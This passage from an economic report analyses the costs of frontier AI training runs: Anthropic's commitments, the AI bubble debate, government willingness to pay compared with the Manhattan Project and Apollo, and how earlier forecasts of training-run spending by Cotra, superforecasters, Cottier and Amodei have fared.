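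However, Anthropic has $900.9 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and another $381 billion between then and the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. Computing and infrastructure took nearly 60% of revenue in the third quarter. For payments of $117 billion a year to take the same share, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, two and a half times its annualised figure for October.

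### The bubble argument

Critics argue that AI companies are building far more than their customers will ever pay for. In 2025, the consulting firm Bain & Company estimated that meeting demand for AI computing would take about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year by 2030. Cloud companies can usually sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so Bain concluded that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year. Even after counting the savings businesses could make by using AI, Bain expected the industry to fall $800 billion short.

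Spending has since exceeded Bain's forecast. The four large technology companies alone plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, although that includes Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. At Bain's ratio of revenue to spending, that much spending would require $2.9 trillion of revenue.

The ratio may be too strict. A simpler test is whether customers pay enough to recover the cost of the equipment with a reasonable return. If equipment lasts six years and investors want 10% a year, each $500 billion spent on equipment has to bring in $115 billion a year. If companies spend $500 billion every year, they will have six years' worth of equipment in use at once, which has to bring in about $690 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and other costs. At the 2026 rate of spending, the equipment would have to bring in about $1 trillion a year, before those other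 costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion.

The investment also brings returns beyond their revenue. Meta uses AI mainly to sell more advertising, and the cloud companies rent computing to thousands of other customers. Microsoft had $677 billion in signed contracts for future business in September, 73% more than a year earlier. But some of this money is counted twice. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracts, then worth $625 billion, and OpenAI can pay its share only with cash from its own sales or investors.

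Those who reject the bubble argument point to revenue growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier. If their annualised revenue only doubled each year, it would pass $2 trillion in late 2030. Doubling each year requires growth of 19% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, although its growth was slowing.

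The revenue figures are open to dispute. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, which encouraged talk of a bubble (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Axios reported that the higher figure had included partners' sales in full, as Anthropic's does. If so, OpenAI's business hadn't shrunk, but the two companies' totals can't be directly compared or added, and $131 billion is only a rough figure.

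How capable AI would have to be to earn $2 trillion a year depends on how much AI companies could charge relative to the wages they replaced. If they could charge only a tenth of those wages, as in the worked example, they would have to replace $20 trillion of wages, or 40% of the world's total, and AI would need to be close to human level to do that. If they could charge half, they would have to replace only $4 trillion, and somewhat better versions of today's products might be enough. Falling prices make the second case less likely, unless AI mostly does work that nobody pays for now.

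A crash would make used and unwanted chips cheap, so a developer with cash could do a large training run for a fraction of the 2026 price. Most developers could not afford to, because investors who had just lost money would be slow to offer more, and they would still owe the old prices on long leases.

The chance of achieving human-level AI can't justify spending on this scale by itself. A 10% chance of the $863 billion prize is worth $86 billion, about 12% of the four companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026. If AI did all paid work, the same chance would be worth $345 billion, less than half of that expenditure. Revenue from advertising, cloud computing and ordinary AI subscriptions has to cover the rest.

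## What governments would pay, and the Manhattan and Apollo comparison

A government may have good reason to pay for a training run that no company should, because the government counts benefits that never reach the developer. In the earlier example of AI that does an accountant's job, the world gains $88,000 a year and the developer keeps $8,000. A government should count the whole $88,000 if the developer, the customer and the accountant all live in its country, but only $8,000 if just the developer lives there.

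Human-level AI could be worth much more to a country than to its developer. In the worked example, AI does work that now costs $12.5 trillion a year in wages. Customers save $11.25 trillion of that, and the developer makes a profit of $0.5 trillion. The United States produces about 28% of world output, so American customers might save $3.1 trillion. If the developer is also American, the national gain is $3.6 trillion a year, about seven times the developer's profit.

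That assumes the people AI replaces find equally useful work. If none of them found any work, their lost wages would cancel nearly all of the gain, leaving about $0.15 trillion, which is less than the developer's profit.

### Tax revenue

American GDP is about $30.5 trillion a year, and the federal government collects roughly 17% of it in taxes. AI that adds 1% to GDP, or $305 billion a year, would bring in about $50 billion a year in federal taxes. If that revenue starts in the third year and never stops, it is worth about $940 billion today at a discount rate of 5%. Raising the chance of getting it by 10 percentage points would be worth $94 billion to the Treasury, slightly more than the $86 billion limit for the company in the worked example.

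Much of the difference comes from the discount rate. At the company's 15% rate, the same revenue would justify spending only $26 billion. A government can use a lower rate because it borrows cheaply and because it taxes whichever American companies are ahead, so its income doesn't end when rivals catch up.

But the government also has a reason to pay less, because companies are already paying for large training runs and the Treasury will tax the winner even if it contributes nothing. If federal money only made the same AI arrive two years sooner, the Treasury would gain two years of revenue, worth about $87 billion if success were certain and $9 billion at a 10% chance.

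The $50 billion estimate also depends on the government taxing the extra income at the same average rate as everything else. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on wages, and AI could shift income from wages to profits. Suppose the government takes 28% of wages but, after deductions for new equipment, only 15% of profits. Moving $1 trillion from wages to profits would then cost it $130 billion a year, more than twice what it gained from the 1% rise in GDP.

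### Military advantage

Governments also worry about who gets human-level AI first. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI (Berg and Ho 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, has repeatedly made the same comparison.

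A security benefit adds a second term to the formula for the most a buyer should pay:

limit = rise in chance of success × national gain + fall in chance that a rival is first × harm if it is

Suppose a rival's lead would force the United States to spend an extra 1% of GDP on defence for ten years. At a 5% discount rate, that would cost about $2.4 trillion. A training run that made this outcome 5 percentage points less likely would be worth $118 billion in avoided defence spending alone.

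Nobody knows the real numbers, and the 5 points are especially doubtful. A rival that sees a large American project may start its own, in which case both countries spend more and the odds hardly change. But a government might reasonably pay more than the formula allows. Unlike a shareholder, a country can't diversify away its risk, so it may pay extra to avoid losing a war, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected losses from fire.

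### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

People who discuss a national AI project usually compare it with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA's spending peaked during Apollo at about 0.8%, or $244 billion.

The NASA figure covers everything the agency did. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives a peak of 0.4% for Apollo alone. That is probably too low. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, warns against using the data behind it because they leave out buildings, staff salaries and other overheads. From NASA's old budget documents, Dreier calculated a total of $25.8 billion for Apollo, compared with $19.4 billion in the older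 data. If the peak year is too low by the same proportion, Apollo's share reached about 0.5%.

The cost in today's money depends on the method of conversion.

| | Manhattan Project | Lunar programme |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the time | $2.2 billion | $28 billion |
| Total, adjusted for inflation | about $33 billion | $338 billion |
| Total, at the same share of today's GDP | about $320 billion | about $1 trillion |
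| Peak year, at the same share of today's GDP | $122 billion | $244 billion (all of NASA) |

The lunar totals come from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* and include the Gemini flights and robotic probes that prepared for Apollo. Dreier also calculated that spending the same share of the American economy on the programme in 2020 would have cost $717 billion. The economy has since grown by more than 40% in dollar terms.

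Adjusting for inflation shows what the same engineers, rockets and concrete would cost now. Scaling by GDP shows what the country would spend if it gave up the same share of its income. The second figure is larger because Americans today produce several times as much as they did in the 1960s, even after inflation. In CBS News' *Apollo 11*, Dreier calls the share of GDP "a statement of economic priority". That makes it the better guide to willingness to pay, since a richer country can give up more, but it doesn't measure how much money a project needs.

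A third method compares the projects by their share of the federal budget. The Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending in its peak year, when the government was also paying for a world war. NASA took 4.4% in 1966. With federal spending now around $7 trillion a year, those shares would be about $70 billion and $310 billion.

The comparison also depends on whether it uses one year of spending or the whole project. Hardware for the largest run that Epoch AI considers feasible in 2030 would cost $200 billion. At today's scale, that is more than the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year, but less than two thirds of what it spent in total. If the government spread the purchase evenly over two years, it would spend less each year than the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

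### Cotra's 1% ceiling

Cotra based her ceiling for one training run on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She set it at 1% of the largest national economy's GDP, which would now be about $305 billion. In reasoning quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she estimated that the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and that Apollo cost 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she set the ceiling above such projects' yearly share of GDP because AI would be worth more economically and strategically.

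Both of her estimates look high. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, only about 1% of a year's output at the time. An annual rate of 0.9% for Apollo over four years would exceed the 0.8% that Berg and Ho give for all of NASA at its peak.

A bigger difficulty is that the ceiling applies to one training run, while the Manhattan Project and Apollo were whole projects. Cotra expected a whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for its final run. A project with a $305 billion final run would therefore cost between $610 billion and $3 trillion. Spread over five years, that is 0.4% to 2% of GDP a year. The low end matches the Manhattan Project's peak, and the high end is more than twice NASA's. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of its research computing in 2024, which suggests a cost near the high end.

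Critics have given several reasons why the ceiling might be too low. When Cotra published her forecast, one reader objected that the companies likely to build such AI sell to the whole world, so their spending should depend on world output, which would raise the ceiling to $1.1 trillion. Cotra had considered using world output, but she would have wanted a smaller percentage of it because she thought people coordinate less well across the world than within a nation-sized group. She kept national GDP because it offered more precedents.

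Governments have also spent far more than 1% of GDP when they thought survival was at stake. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts American spending on the Second World War at 37.8% of GDP in 1944. The same share today would be $11.5 trillion a year. The 1% ceiling is therefore a guess about peacetime spending. But in wartime the government bought ships, aircraft, food and soldiers' labour from across the economy, whereas a training run needs chips, and factories can't quickly make many more of them.

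Another reader argued that a government could get more computation for its money by pressing chip makers to sell closer to cost. Nvidia was charging about $33,000 for an H100 chip in 2023, and the reader guessed that it could break even at $1,500. That guess leaves out much of the cost of designing the chip, packaging it and equipping it with memory. Even if it were right, the 22-fold price cut would reduce the total cost of a final run by only 42%, because chips made up 44% of that cost in Cottier and colleagues' study. The same budget would buy about 1.7 times as much computation. Nvidia would also have less money and less reason to develop the next chip.

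### Whether past spending was rational

The price the United States paid for the atomic bomb is poor evidence of what the bomb was worth, because nobody agreed to that price in advance. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost roughly 15 times as much by 1946. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check". Officials kept paying in stages, and each payment can be sensible even when the total would have seemed absurd at the start.

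A better test compares the cost with what was at stake. At 37.8% of GDP, the war cost the United States about $230 million a day in 1944, so the Manhattan Project cost about as much as ten days of fighting. An official who gave the project a 10% chance of success could have justified it on financial grounds alone if a bomb would shorten the war by about three months. Any lives saved, or not having to face a German bomb, would have been further benefits. This calculation doesn't use the 0.4% of GDP figure, and it would have supported spending several times as much.

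The fear behind the Manhattan Project was mistaken, because Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. American leaders couldn't have known that in 1942, so the decision to start the project may still have been right. Anyone estimating how close a rival is to human-level AI could make the same mistake, because secrecy makes it easy to overestimate an opponent.

Apollo is harder to judge because its main benefit was prestige in the competition with the Soviet Union, and nobody has a convincing way to put a price on that. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and then fell quickly. Paying 0.8% of GDP for a few years doesn't show that a government would do so for a decade without a result.

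People also choose precedents that succeeded. After the oil embargo of 1973, the American government began a programme of energy research that cost $118 billion over 35 years, compared with $98 billion for Apollo on the Congressional Research Service's figures (both in 2008 dollars). Most observers consider the energy programme less successful. Its annual spending peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, but the Congressional Research Service points to other differences. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single, clear goal, and the government was the only customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell in a market.

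A project to build human-level AI would fall somewhere in between. It would have the military motive of the Manhattan Project, and the government would certainly be a customer. But most of the benefit would come from private businesses using the AI, and experts could argue for years about whether a model had reached human level, whereas it was obvious that the atomic bomb had worked.

### What an American national project could train

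In a study published by Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho calculate how large a training run the United States could do through a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They define this as a project that the government starts, that pools private companies' computing resources, and that spends a share of GDP similar to either program's peak. They assume the money and political support are available and ask what physical limits remain.

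Suppose the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware, and each year's chips give 30% more computation per dollar. Then

computing power = 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar

Running these chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation, with less precise arithmetic that doubles their speed, gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project took over most of the resulting American chips, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Overall, they estimate 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and two years ahead of the existing trend.

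The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. An earlier Epoch AI report found that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take around five years to build. Berg and Ho still don't expect electricity to be the main obstacle, because American power companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could concentrate that capacity in one place for about $8 billion, plus whatever it paid to build faster. It could also use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put government orders ahead of others, much as the Manhattan Project used a top priority rating to get its materials.

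Berg and Ho list several reasons the estimate could be too optimistic. A government might start such a project only during a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and that crisis could keep the chips from arriving. Buying so many chips would raise their price. Developers also need time for trial runs before attempting one 500 times larger than any before it, and a bigger budget doesn't make those trials much faster.

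The Manhattan and Apollo comparisons don't show whether the project would be worth its price. Three years at NASA's peak share would put about $585 billion into hardware. Chips will be cheaper by 2030, and Epoch AI estimated that a somewhat larger run then would cost $200 billion. Rushing would therefore cost about $385 billion extra. If the run has a 10% chance of success and brings human-level AI forward by two years, the AI would have to be worth about $2.3 trillion a year to Americans, or 7.5% of GDP, to justify the extra cost. That is close to the 8.3% rise in GDP in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, which falls well short of human-level AI. The project therefore looks defensible if a 10% chance is realistic, especially if the government can rent out the chips afterwards. At a 1% chance it looks like a bad investment, unless the security benefit is very large.

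Private spending has since overtaken the study's budget. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditure of about $730 billion for 2026 alone, almost exactly what the imagined project would spend in three years. Much of that money pays for other things, and no single developer controls it. A government could now contribute mainly by concentrating resources in one project. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling computing would by itself make the largest project 4 to 5 times bigger, equivalent to about a year of progress.

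The government could pool chips by renting them instead of buying them. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the equivalent of 27 million H100s for 100 days would cost $130 billion, close to the Manhattan Project's peak year. The real price would be higher, perhaps much higher, because the government would have to outbid every business that uses those chips.

### Railways, telecoms and AI

Private investors have put larger shares of GDP into new technologies than the government put into the Manhattan Project or Apollo. American railway construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s, the historian Liaquat Ahamed writes in Fortune (2026). The network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and a financial crash followed in 1873. Telecommunications spending peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). When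 that industry crashed, most of its new fibre-optic cable was unused.

Estimates for AI differ because they count different things.

| Investment | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, average for the 1870s and 1880s | 2.5% |
| Telecommunications, 2000 | 1.2% |
| Housing, 2005 | 6.6% |
| AI infrastructure in the US, early 2026 | 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure in the US, early 2026 | 1.4–1.5% |
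| Five cloud companies' capital expenditure, early 2026 | 2% |
| Largest cloud companies' capital expenditure, forecast for 2027–29 | 3% |

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts spending on data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier level of 0.7%. This includes computers not used for AI. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer purchases and attributes everything above it to AI, which comes to about 0.8% of GDP, the same share as NASA's spending at its peak. This method would miss some AI spending if companies have been cutting back on ordinary computers to pay for it.

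The 2% comes from Klein's *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (2026) and covers about $150 billion of spending in one quarter by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It is higher partly because these companies also build abroad. The 3% is a consensus forecast reported by Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, which has lent heavily against AI chips and so has a stake in the boom.

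AI investment still isn't unusually large by historical standards. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) puts it at around 1% of GDP in mid-2025, including new chip factories. That was about as large as the American shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the rise in technology investment during the 1990s. Japan's property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP.

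The railways suggest that investment in a whole industry can exceed 1% of GDP, even for twenty years. They are weaker evidence about a single training run, because hundreds of companies built them and a finished stretch of track could earn money while the rest was under construction. No private investor has put close to 1% of American GDP into a single project that couldn't earn money in stages.

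The size of a boom doesn't show that the spending was wise. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that competition leads AI companies to invest about 50% more than is efficient. Governments share in the losses. Aldasoro and colleagues find that economic growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. If American GDP ended up 1% lower, the Treasury would lose about $50 billion a year, as much as it would gain if AI raised GDP by 1%.

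### What governments have committed

No government is known to have committed anything close to the Manhattan Project's share of GDP to training human-level AI. The largest American programme with a similar reputation is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy-led effort to speed up scientific research with AI. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Even if they spent it all in one year, that would be 0.016% of GDP, about a 24th of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

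The money is also spread thinly. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Scientists submitted more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). The projects aim to use AI to do science, not to carry out a single enormous training run.

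Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have promised the government's programme $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The White House's senior science adviser told Congress in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). By contrast, NASA's budget grew in the 1960s along with the ambition to reach the Moon.

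The US government has spent more on chip supply. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for American semiconductor factories. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, relies on private money.

Other governments have announced programmes of various sizes. The amounts in the table are totals for several years, and some cover more than AI.

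| Government | Announced programme | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) national AI investment fund, 2025 | 0.04% |
| European Union | €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, 2025 | 0.1% |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for AI and chips by 2030, announced in 2024 | 1.6% |
| India | 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) national AI programme, 2024 | 0.03% |

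Japan's total is the largest relative to its economy, but it covers about seven years and much of it goes to chip factories. China's figure leaves out most of the state's support. A separate national fund for semiconductors has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and the state-owned Bank of China promised at least a trillion yuan of finance for the AI industry over five years. Local governments add their own funds and cheap electricity. Some of this money would have reached the same companies anyway, and banks expect repayment, so adding up the announcements would exaggerate what the Chinese state is paying. But a secret military programme wouldn't appear in any of these figures.

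A government could value human-level AI highly and still commit this little. As long as American companies keep spending hundreds of billions of dollars, the American government can expect much of the tax revenue and many of the benefits to citizens without paying for a training run. It can also help those companies cheaply by approving power plants faster or restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. The argument for a large public budget would be much stronger if private investment collapsed or if the government believed a rival was about to build human-level AI first.

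## How forecasts of the largest training run have fared

Since 2020, several forecasters have predicted the dollar cost of the largest training run in a future year, and many of those predictions can now be checked. Some started from developers' recent spending and added a little, while others considered what developers could afford and what they might gain.

How accurate a forecast looks depends on whether the forecaster meant amortised cost or the capital cost of the equipment. The most expensive run on record as of July 2026 had an amortised cost of about $400 million. If its capital cost was 20 times as much, as GPT-4's was, it used about $8 billion of equipment. The ratios for other models give a range of $4 billion to $40 billion.

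### Cotra's path to $1 billion

In a 2020 report, Cotra predicted that the computation for the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In passages that Hadshar quotes, she noted that spending would have to double about every six months to reach that level, which matched her understanding of the recent pace. She also noted that companies such as Google could afford it. She thought there was enough excitement about the technology for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that earned little at first.

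Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to grow more slowly after 2025, and worked backwards from what a company could pay in 2040. The largest technology companies each had more than $50 billion in cash and a market value about ten times that. For a project that might produce transformative AI, such a company could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. Cotra concluded that by 2040 a project might cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and its final training run about $100 billion.

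Spending would have to double every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. Cotra rounded this to about two years in her text but used 2.5 in her model. Spending in 2040 would be $181 billion if it doubled every two years and $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5 years.

The most expensive known run by the end of 2025 had an amortised cost of $400 million, which is closer to Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million than to her main forecast of $1 billion. But she used rental prices for computation, which were about twice the amortised cost in the Cottier study. At rental prices the record run would have cost about $800 million, only 20% less than her main forecast. Her forecast was too cautious as an estimate of capital cost, since GPT-4 had already used about $800 million of equipment.

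Cotra's short-term guesses were much worse. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Ben Cottier estimated in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) that the chips for the most expensive known run of 2021 had cost only $2 million to $3 million. Cotra was also counting unreleased models, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much, but her forecast would still be far too high. Because it missed so badly after one year, its closeness after five was probably partly luck.

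### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

The median superforecaster expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Superforecasters also gave figures that they thought the cost had only a 5% chance of exceeding, and the median of those was $70 million.

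Training GPT-4 had probably cost more than the $35 million forecast before the tournament even closed. OpenAI finished the run in August 2022 for about $40 million, and the question counted unreleased models. Outsiders couldn't have known this, but the forecast would have been too low anyway. If costs had kept growing 2.4-fold per year after GPT-4's release, as they had since 2016, the largest run at the end of 2024 would have cost about $190 million.

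The long-range forecasts did even worse. The superforecasters' median answers imply that spending would double every 8.4 years and reach about $300 million in 2050, but the most expensive training run had already passed that by July 2026. Their high-end answers imply about $1 billion in 2050, and a developer may already have exceeded that too.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers on spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the chance that somebody could afford the computation needed for transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%. The median arrival date moved from 2050 to around 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed more to the change than either chip prices or algorithms.

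### Extending past trends

Cottier's 2023 study estimated the cost of the final training run for each of 124 AI systems published from 2009 to 2022. It based each estimate on the run's FLOP and spread the price of the chips over two years of use. These amortised costs cover only the chips.

Training costs grew about 3.1-fold a year across all the systems, but only about 1.6-fold a year among the 25 that were unusually large for their time. Cottier then calculated when a run would cost $233 billion, the ceiling Cotra had proposed, which was 1% of American GDP in 2021. Starting from Google's Minerva, a $3.27 million run in mid-2022, costs would reach that ceiling in 2032 on the faster trend and in 2047 on the slower one.

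He trusted neither date. For his best guess, he started from $380 million in 2025, to allow for costs his estimates had missed, and used the slower growth rate. That forecast reaches the ceiling in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062.

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year. The table extends each forecast to July 2026, without adjusting for inflation.

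| Forecast | Growth assumed | Largest run in July 2026 | Compared with the $400 million record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years from 2025 | $1.5–1.7 billion | 4 times as much |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Doubles every 8.4 years from 2024 | $40 million | A tenth |
| Cottier, 2023, largest systems | 1.6-fold a year | $21 million | A twentieth |
| Cottier, 2023, all systems | 3.1-fold a year | $300 million | Three quarters |
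| Cottier, 2023, best guess | 1.6-fold a year from 2025 | $760 million | 1.9 times as much |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 2.4-fold a year | $740 million | 1.9 times as much |

Cotra's forecast is only about twice the record if the record is also priced at rental rates. A developer may have secretly completed a run with an amortised cost of $2 billion, in which case her forecast is the closest of the six. The superforecasters' median and the trend for the largest systems are too low on any measure.

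The record also implies a new date for reaching the 1% ceiling, which is now about $305 billion. If the amortised cost of the largest run doubles every year from $400 million, it will reach the ceiling in early 2036. The capital cost, doubling at the same rate from $8 billion, would reach it in late 2031.

### Why the cautious forecasters missed

Training costs seemed to have levelled off when the tournament began. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go, had set a record in 2017 with about $1.5 million of chip use. Cottier's 2023 estimates put the next record in late 2021, at $2.1 million. One tournament team gave a higher figure but also saw no growth, writing that training costs had been stuck around $10 million for years. However, AlphaGo Zero was an extreme outlier, and a trend that starts from such a high point will look slow even if most developers are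 rapidly increasing their spending.

An earlier forecast had proved too high, which also encouraged caution. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest runs had been doubling every three to four months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. One team calculated that a run in 2021 would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion to stay on that trend, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Lohn and Musser also argued in *AI and Compute* that such growth couldn't last and that a slowdown might already have started. They were right that tenfold growth would end, but Epoch AI finds that training computation has still grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and chip prices haven't fallen nearly fast enough to keep costs flat.

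Some forecasters expected a shortage of text to limit the size of training runs. DeepMind had shown with a model called Chinchilla that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they used. One team inferred that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, but GPT-4's training run used more than 30 times as much computation as Chinchilla's.

Developers used most of the savings from cheaper chips and better algorithms to train bigger models, although other forecasters had expected those savings to make large budgets unnecessary. The worked example suggests that cheaper computation need not reduce the best amount to spend. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, that amount is $37 billion whether computation is cheap or expensive, because a lower price improves the odds at every budget without changing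 how much the next dollar adds to them.

Meta and Google were also cutting costs in 2022, and even Cotra became slightly less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025 because technology shares had fallen. Forecasters could revise their forecasts until October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The revenue that followed gave companies a reason that didn't depend on human-level AI to pay for larger runs.

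That revenue also makes the results a weak test of how much companies will pay for a chance at human-level AI. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. Someone with that view would expect little spending on such a distant goal. But customers were paying for ordinary chatbots and coding tools, so the forecasters could still be right about transformative AI even though they were wrong about spending.

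### Close on spending, far too late on AI

Cotra's spending forecast has held up much better than her forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared recent growth rates with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson were both fairly close on spending and the price of computation. They expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than they had assumed.

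Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that researchers had halved the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research instead found that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

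The superforecasters came closer on this point, although they were asked only about image recognition. They expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of three each year, which means it halves in less than eight months.

Over five years, improvement of 30% a year makes each unit of computation 3.7 times as useful, while threefold improvement each year makes it 243 times as useful. A company that had budgeted from Cotra's report would have set aside roughly the right amount for 2025, but would have got about 65 times as much as it expected from each dollar of computation. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the estimated arrival of human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

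*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the 2026 review, argues that this is too generous to Cotra because she got the hard part, estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, seriously wrong. The review defends her estimate on the grounds that the forecast barely changes when only the most plausible comparison with the human brain is kept. Nobody can settle the argument before human-level AI exists. But neither side's case depends on her spending forecast, which could be accurate even if the money bought far too little computation to train human-level AI.

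Even the spending forecast may become less accurate. The review compares growth in spending on chips and data centres, whereas Cotra forecast the cost of a single training run. She expected that cost to rise by only 32% to 41% a year after 2025, but the record cost has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4. If the doubling continues, then from around 2030 the largest run will cost more than she predicted. She expected growth to slow because companies would approach the limit of what they could raise, but four technology companies already plan capital expenditure of about $730 billion for 2026.

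### Amodei's $10 billion models

Amodei gave much higher figures in 2024. In April he told the journalist Ezra Klein that current models cost around $100 million to train and that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. He said the cost would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. That summer he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that models costing $10 billion or even $100 billion could arrive between 2025 and 2027.

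He didn't specify which cost he meant, and the answer decides whether he was right about $10 billion.

| What $10 billion might mean | Estimate for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the largest run | Several hundred million to $3 billion | Too high |
| Capital cost of the largest run on record | About $8 billion, possibly $4–40 billion | About right |
| One leading developer's research computing for the year | About $30 billion at OpenAI | Too low |

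The amortised reading looks especially doubtful for Anthropic's own models at the time. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Larger models would have cost more than this mid-sized one, but $10 billion is hundreds of times Sonnet's training cost.

The $100 billion forecast has a year left. A $100 billion cluster would cost about 12 times as much as the equipment used for the record run, which was worth an estimated $8 billion. An amortised cost of $100 billion would be 250 times the record run's. Amodei knew more about planned runs than the tournament's forecasters did, but he was also raising money for a company that needed investors to believe in very large runs.

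### Projections for 2030

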